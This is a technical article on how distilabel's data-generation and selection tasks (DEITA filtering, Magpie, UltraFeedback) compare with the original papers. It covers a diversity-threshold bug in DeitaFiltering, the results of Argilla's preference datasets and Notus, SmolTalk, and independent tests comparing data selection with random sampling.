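Argilla's tutorial *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, which shares the paper's title, connects these parts differently. Its pipeline starts from 50 instructions, has gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite and score them, and selects from the rewritten texts themselves. It uses the general EvolInstruct task for the instructions, although Argilla made the EvolComplexity variant for this method. It stores every round of rewriting, which avoids the answer-grouping error in EvolInstruct.

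With five rewrites at each stage, the number of calls grows quickly:

| Stage | Result | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite 50 instructions five times | 300 instructions, with the originals | 250 |
| Answer each instruction | 300 pairs | 300 |
| Score each group of six instructions | 300 complexity scores | 50 |
| Rewrite 300 answers five times | 1,800 candidate pairs | 1,500 |
| Score each group of six answers | 1,800 quality scores | 300 |
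| Total | | 2,400 |

That is 48 calls for every starting instruction, not counting the 1,800 embeddings. The filter then keeps at most 500 pairs, or ten per starting instruction. At the same rate, a dataset of 6,000 pairs would need 600 starting instructions and 28,800 calls, slightly more than the paper's fixed number of calls. But those pairs would all be variations on 600 instructions, whereas the paper's method selects from 300,000 existing pairs.

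The tutorial's scores also mean something different from the paper's, because the judge compares six versions of one instruction and rates each only against the others. In the tutorial's example, two rewrites turn "How many fish are there in a dozen fish?" into a question about the average weight of a dozen trout from an Alaskan river. A judge would probably give the trout question the higher score, but a group that begins with a graduate-level proof may well get the same range of scores. The paper's trained scorers can learn a common scale from 2,000 groups, but the tutorial sorts the raw scores from all the groups together, so a mildly complicated question about trout can rank above a much harder proof that was the easiest in its group.

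The paper's results are therefore not evidence for the tutorial's pipeline. They concern selection from a pool, whereas the tutorial generates new data and discards the weaker versions. The pipeline may still be useful, especially for someone with few instructions and no existing dataset.

### The DeitaFiltering step

DeitaFiltering multiplies the two scores, as in the paper, and sorts the rows by the product. If a row has only one score, the step uses that score, which usually puts the row far down the list. In the code for 1.3.2 in Argilla's *Extra*, the diversity check differs from the paper's in two ways.

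The first concerns the threshold, which is 0.9 by default. The step keeps a row only if its cosine distance from its nearest neighbor is at least 0.9. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so the similarity must be 0.1 or less. The paper only requires a similarity below 0.9, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.1 in the code. Argilla probably took both the number and the word "distance" from the paper's confusing formula and reversed the inequality so that the step would remove similar rows. The default is therefore very strict and may reject nearly everything in an ordinary dataset. The tutorial uses 0.04, which suggests that Argilla found the default unworkable there. That value suits the tutorial's embeddings, which come from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and a different embedding model may need another.

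Changing the threshold doesn't fix the other problem. The paper compares each candidate with the examples already selected, so when two are near-copies, the better one stays. DeitaFiltering compares each row with every other row in the dataset, so both near-copies fail the check and disappear. The example in Argilla's documentation has three rows and a budget of one:

| Row | Complexity × quality | Distance from nearest neighbor | Paper's rule | DeitaFiltering |
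|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.90 | | selected |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | | rejected |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.25 | selected | rejected |

Rows 2 and 3 are close together, so the step rejects both and returns the row with the lowest score. Under the paper's rule, row 3 comes first in the sorted list and fills the budget.

This behavior is a particular problem in the tutorial's pipeline, where each starting instruction produces 36 closely related pairs. A pair is kept if it differs enough from all the related pairs, and an off-topic rewrite easily does. The code in the development version of Argilla's *Extra* is the same, so users of 1.5.3 should expect the same results.

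A workaround is to set the threshold below zero, which disables the check, and make the budget as large as the dataset. The step then returns all the rows in order of score, and a short loop can apply the paper's rule to them.

### Selecting from an existing dataset

A user who already has a large dataset can leave out the rewriting tasks and connect the scorers to it directly. ComplexityScorer takes a list of instructions, which need not be versions of one another, and QualityScorer takes an instruction with one or more responses. This is close to the direct scoring that Liu and colleagues tested, with poor results. They had ChatGPT score 50,000 pairs from their better pool and trained on the 6,000 with the highest complexity. The resulting model scored 5.16 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection. Selecting for quality gave 5.61. The trained complexity scorer reached only 5.73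 with the same 50,000 pairs, so part of the shortfall may come from the smaller pool. A current judge model would probably make finer distinctions than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but it is still worth comparing its selection with a random one before paying to score a whole dataset.

Using trained scorers is more faithful to the paper. Liu and colleagues released their models, and OpenDCAI's *DeitaQualityFilter* (2025) already applies a Llama-based scorer to existing instruction-response pairs and keeps those within a chosen range. DeitaFiltering needs only the columns `evol_instruction_score`, `evol_response_score` and `embedding`, so a user can compute the scores outside distilabel and load them with the data.

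Memory limits the size of the dataset, however, because the step computes the similarity of every row to every other row in a single matrix. For the paper's pool of 300,000 pairs, that matrix has 90 billion entries and takes up about 720 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For the 20,000 highest-scoring pairs, it takes up 3.2 gigabytes, so it makes sense to sort by score and cut the list before running the filter.

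## What datasets and training runs built with the tasks show

A difference between a paper's method and a task's code matters only if it makes the data worse. Users usually check this by training a model on the data, which nearly always tests a whole pipeline because they rarely run one task alone. A typical pipeline for preference data generates instructions, collects several answers to each, has a judge model rate the answers, and turns the ratings into pairs. A common pipeline for instruction tuning generates conversations with Magpie, scores them with a reward model, and removes those that score badly or are too similar to others.

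### A preference pipeline, step by step

*Create a Mathematical Preference Dataset with distilabel*, by Berenstein and Han Díaz, is a complete example in Mistral's cookbook that uses distilabel 1.1.1. Its seed data are ten mathematical topics, such as "Linear Equations" and "Determinants".

1. SelfInstruct has Mistral 7B write five questions about each topic.
2. A formatting step gives each question its own row.
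3. Two TextGeneration tasks answer every question, one with Mistral 7B and one with the larger Mixtral 8x7B.
4. Another formatting step puts the two answers into one list.
5. UltraFeedback has Mistral Large give both answers an overall rating.
6. FormatTextGenerationDPO uses the ratings to fill a `chosen` and a `rejected` column.

If SelfInstruct returns all its questions, the run makes 160 model calls and produces 50 rows in about ten minutes. No step removes ties, which are likely when a judge rates only two answers on a five-point scale. The judge also has no reference solution, so it can rate a well-written wrong answer above a clumsy correct one. If Mixtral's answers usually get the higher rating, DPO may teach a model Mixtral's style along with its mathematics. An optional step sends the rows to Argilla's annotation tool, where a person could catch some of these problems. Berenstein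 and Han Díaz don't train a model on the result, so the example shows how to connect the tasks but not how good the data is.

### The Orca and Capybara preference sets

Argilla trained models on some of its own datasets. The best-documented case starts from Intel's Orca pairs, 12,859 records in which the response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is always marked as the better one. According to Argilla's *distilabeled OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*, the company shuffled the responses in each pair so that their order would not reveal which was marked as better, then had GPT-4 Turbo rate both using JudgeLMTask, a task from distilabel's 0.x versions. The task is named after a paper about specially trained judge models, but Argilla used a general model as the judge.

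GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the original preference in about 7,000 pairs, reversed it in about 2,000 and rated about 4,000 as ties. Argilla then dropped the ties, the pairs whose preferred response scored below 8, and a few questions that also appear in GSM8K's training data, leaving 5,922 pairs. For the comparison, Argilla used the same starting model and DPO recipe as mlabonne's *NeuralHermes 2.5*, which was trained on the original pairs.

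| Training | Average of four benchmark suites | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no DPO | 52.42 | 26.08 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 53.51 | 61.30 |
| DPO on re-rated pairs, looser filter | 54.02 | 65.13 |
| DPO on re-rated pairs, final filter | 54.04 | 66.34 |

DPO on the original pairs raised the average by about a point, and re-rating and filtering together added about half a point more. The stricter filter made almost no difference. Argilla did not test the reversals and the removal of ties separately, so either could be responsible for the gain. The starting model's very low GSM8K score is probably due more to how it formatted its answers than to its arithmetic.

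The evidence for the Capybara set, about 7,560 preference pairs for multi-turn conversations, is weaker. Argilla's *CapybaraHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B* accompanied the dataset's release, but the model was trained on a mixture called DPO mix 7k and compared only with the same model without DPO. With DPO, its MT-Bench score rose from 7.29 to 7.56 on the second turn of each conversation and stayed flat on the first. This is consistent with multi-turn pairs improving multi-turn chat, but DPO on another dataset might have had the same effect.

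Other developers have since used both sets. *DPO Kernels* (2025) trains on the re-rated Orca pairs, among other data. Oumi lists both sets, along with a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, as part of a popular 40,000-pair mixture. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares an ORPO mixture of this kind with other preference datasets on six models. Training on the mixture improved five of the models and made the sixth, SmolLM3, slightly worse. The mixture did better than UltraFeedback on three of the six, and the preference data from the Tulu 3 project did better than both on all six.

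### Notus and the errors in UltraFeedback

Argilla released Notus, a 7B chat model, in December 2023 after closely examining the original UltraFeedback data. To build the training set, Argilla reused GPT-4's published ratings and changed only how it turned them into pairs. It did not use a distilabel task to produce the set.

Hugging Face had already trained a model called Zephyr on the same data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes each of Zephyr's pairs as the highest-scoring response and one of the other three, chosen at random. When Argilla sorted the data by score, it found responses that had the top overall score of 10 but a harshly negative critique. It reported the bug and traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. In the meantime, it used the average of the four aspect ratings instead of the overall scores.

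The preferred response changed in about half of cases. The faulty examples make up only about 3% of the dataset, so most of the changes must come from the switch to aspect ratings.

Notus offers the cleanest comparison of the group because Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* gives the preference data as its only difference from Zephyr. Their scores are close. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench to Zephyr's 7.34, and 91.4% on AlpacaEval to Zephyr's 90.6%, a difference of about seven prompts out of 805. On seven academic tests, Notus averaged 52.9 and Zephyr 52.2. TruthfulQA, one of the seven, isn't a fair test for either model because UltraFeedback contains some of its prompts. Without it, Notus averages 52.6 and Zephyr 51.3.

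Replacing half of the preferred responses thus had little effect on chat quality and perhaps a small benefit elsewhere. This suggests that the choice between distilabel's default overall rating and separate ratings for four aspects is not critical. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because Zephyr's scores included the errors and came from a judge that saw one response at a time. Argilla did not establish which kind of rating would work better on corrected data.

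Both approaches still give each pair a single verdict. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, the verdict has to favor one of them, and a user who trains on it adopts that choice.

### magpie-ultra and SmolTalk

SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, is the largest test of distilabel's output so far. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes SmolTalk, the model's instruction dataset of 1.1 million examples, and reports that distilabel generated the new parts. The biggest part is magpie-ultra, with 431,000 conversations.

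Argilla's first version of magpie-ultra had 50,000 raw conversations. The version for SmolTalk started from a million and changed much of the Magpie paper's procedure. It used Llama 3.1 405B instead of Llama 3 70B, steered the topics with system prompts, and generated conversations with three turns instead of two. Two smaller Llama models then checked quality and safety, the reward model ArmoRM scored the conversations, and an embedding model found near-duplicates to remove.

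The team also used Magpie's method more narrowly, to generate instructions with precise constraints, such as a word limit. They gave Qwen2.5 72B a targeted system prompt and generated 550,000 instructions with responses. Removing pairs with contradictory constraints or wrong responses left 56,300. Removing overlaps with IFEval, a test of this skill, reduced the set to 36,000. It makes sense to plan for similar losses when running the Magpie task for a specialized dataset.

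The researchers compared several datasets by training the SmolLM2 base model on each for one pass. Magpie-Pro is the original Magpie authors' dataset. "magpie-ultra+" combines magpie-ultra with the constraint data, a rewriting dataset and a summarization dataset.

| Training data | IFEval | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 30.0 | 1.02 | 42.9 | 12.8 | 20.3 |
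| UltraChat | 27.3 | 4.66 | 30.4 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Magpie-Pro, single-turn | 30.5 | 4.31 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| Magpie-Pro, multi-turn | 31.7 | 5.40 | 20.6 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| magpie-ultra | 35.5 | 5.22 | 24.3 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| magpie-ultra+ | 48.2 | 5.28 | 19.9 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| Full SmolTalk | 46.7 | 5.49 | 43.8 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

Compared with multi-turn Magpie-Pro, its closest counterpart, magpie-ultra was better at following constraints and at mathematics, equal on knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and slightly worse at chat. OpenHermes easily beat magpie-ultra on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but its MT-Bench score is almost the lowest possible, which looks more like a formatting failure than a sign of poor data. The IFEval score rose sharply from magpie-ultra to magpie-ultra+, but the team had modeled the constraint data on that test, and the GSM8K score fell. Two existing datasets, NuminaMath and MetaMathQA,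 helped the full mixture recover the lost mathematics performance.

SmolTalk also seems larger than necessary. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares it with Tulu 3's instruction data, labels every example for task type and quality, and builds a mixture from both. The mixture has 14% fewer examples than either source and matches or exceeds them on key benchmarks.

For its final DPO stage, the SmolLM2 team tried several public preference datasets, including ones based on Orca and Capybara, and found the original UltraFeedback the most consistently effective.

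### Why a better model doesn't establish fidelity

None of these experiments compares a distilabel task with the original authors' code, and no such comparison appears to have been published. It would need the same seed data, generator, judge, filters, base model and training settings, so that only the code differed. Magpie would be a good place to start, because its authors have released their raw data and named the models that generated it.

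Much more than the code changed in the experiments above. magpie-ultra did better than Magpie-Pro on most tests, but either its generator, which is almost six times as large, or its filters, which aren't part of the Magpie task, could explain that alone. A pipeline can also succeed despite a faulty component. For example, if DeitaFiltering discards both of two near-copies instead of keeping one, a strong generator may still produce enough good examples for the model to improve.

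*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) shows how much the responses themselves can matter. It collects new responses to UltraFeedback's prompts and tries several ways of choosing which two to compare. DPO on randomly chosen pairs raised the average over four benchmarks by 0.046, compared with 0.036 for UltraFeedback's original pairs, even though random selection is a cruder procedure. Conversely, a task that reproduces a published method exactly will give disappointing data if the user connects it to a weak model.

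### Independent tests of data selection

Reproducing a published method faithfully is useful only if the method works. Researchers have tested DEITA-style selection most thoroughly, usually against a random sample of the same size, which takes no effort to choose.

*MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) each selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3's instruction data. Each paper promotes its own method and uses DEITA and random selection as baselines. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, with equal weight for objective tests and chat tests.

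| Paper | Base model | DEITA | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIG* | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.83 | 51.81 | +1.02 |
| *MIG* | Mistral 7B | 47.69 | 48.51 | −0.82 |
| *MIG* | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.11 | 57.32 | +0.79 |
| *H-MSAE* | Qwen3 1.7B | 44.10 | 43.33 | +0.77 |
| *H-MSAE* | Qwen3 4B | 55.18 | 55.54 | −0.36 |
| *H-MSAE* | Qwen3 8B | 57.72 | 57.33 | +0.39 |

DEITA beat random selection in four of six comparisons, and its average advantage across all six was 0.3 points. The loss on Mistral comes entirely from one coding test, on which DEITA scored 11.6 and random selection scored 42.1. Even the wins are small compared with the variation between random samples. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) drew five random samples of 10,000 from a million examples, and the resulting Qwen2 models differed by up to 2.2 points on a similar set of tests.

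*H-MSAE* also reports that DEITA's selection scored lower than the random sample on DEITA's own quality scorer, averaging 3.78 against 3.85. The random sample was more varied as well. The selection's quality was probably lower because DEITA multiplies the quality score by the complexity score, so a very complex example can be selected despite a mediocre response. Selection took 11 hours and 38 minutes on one high-end GPU.

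DEITA looks better with smaller pools. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested several selection methods on four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples, choosing at most 10,000. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, though its lead shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. However, on three of the four datasets, running DEITA cost about twice as much as training on the full dataset. For the 52,000 Alpaca examples, selection cost $33.80 and full training cost $15.60.

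Xia and colleagues went further and concluded that random selection is usually the best choice for very large pools. None of the six methods they tested beat it significantly on two large datasets. They left out DEITA because of its cost, so their result is only indirect evidence about it. They also found that grouping similar examples and using length to choose within each group was a cheap alternative that helped Llama 3 but not Qwen2.

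Defenders of selection reply that the outcome depends on the budget and the pool. Careful choice should matter most with a small budget, which leaves no room for redundant examples. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) partly supports this. The method that worked best with a few hundred or thousand examples generally lost its advantage as the budget grew toward 10,000, but with a different pool no method showed a consistent pattern. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports a method that beat random selection at every budget from 3,000 to 25,000, though from a pool of only 52,000 examples.

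Selection can still help when the pool is large. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose 10,000 examples per task from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. Four of the seven methods did worse with the larger pool. RDS+, which looks for examples similar to a few samples of the target task, improved from 46.4 to 50.5, and it also beat random selection when choosing up to 2.5 million examples. But unlike DEITA, RDS+ requires the target task to be known in advance. The general-purpose methods proposed in *MIG* and *H-MSAE* beat random selection by about two to four points in the same experiments where DEITA gained almost nothing. *H-MSAE* combines DEITA's quality scorer with a better measure of variety and a control on length, so the scorer may still be useful.

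These results are roughly an upper bound for distilabel users, because the published method uses trained scorers, while the distilabel version uses a general judge model and the faulty diversity check in DeitaFiltering. Training on the whole dataset is the sensible first step if it is feasible. Selection is more promising when training is limited to a few thousand examples from a much larger pool. Even then, it is worth first training on two or three random samples of the same size to see how much scores vary by chance.
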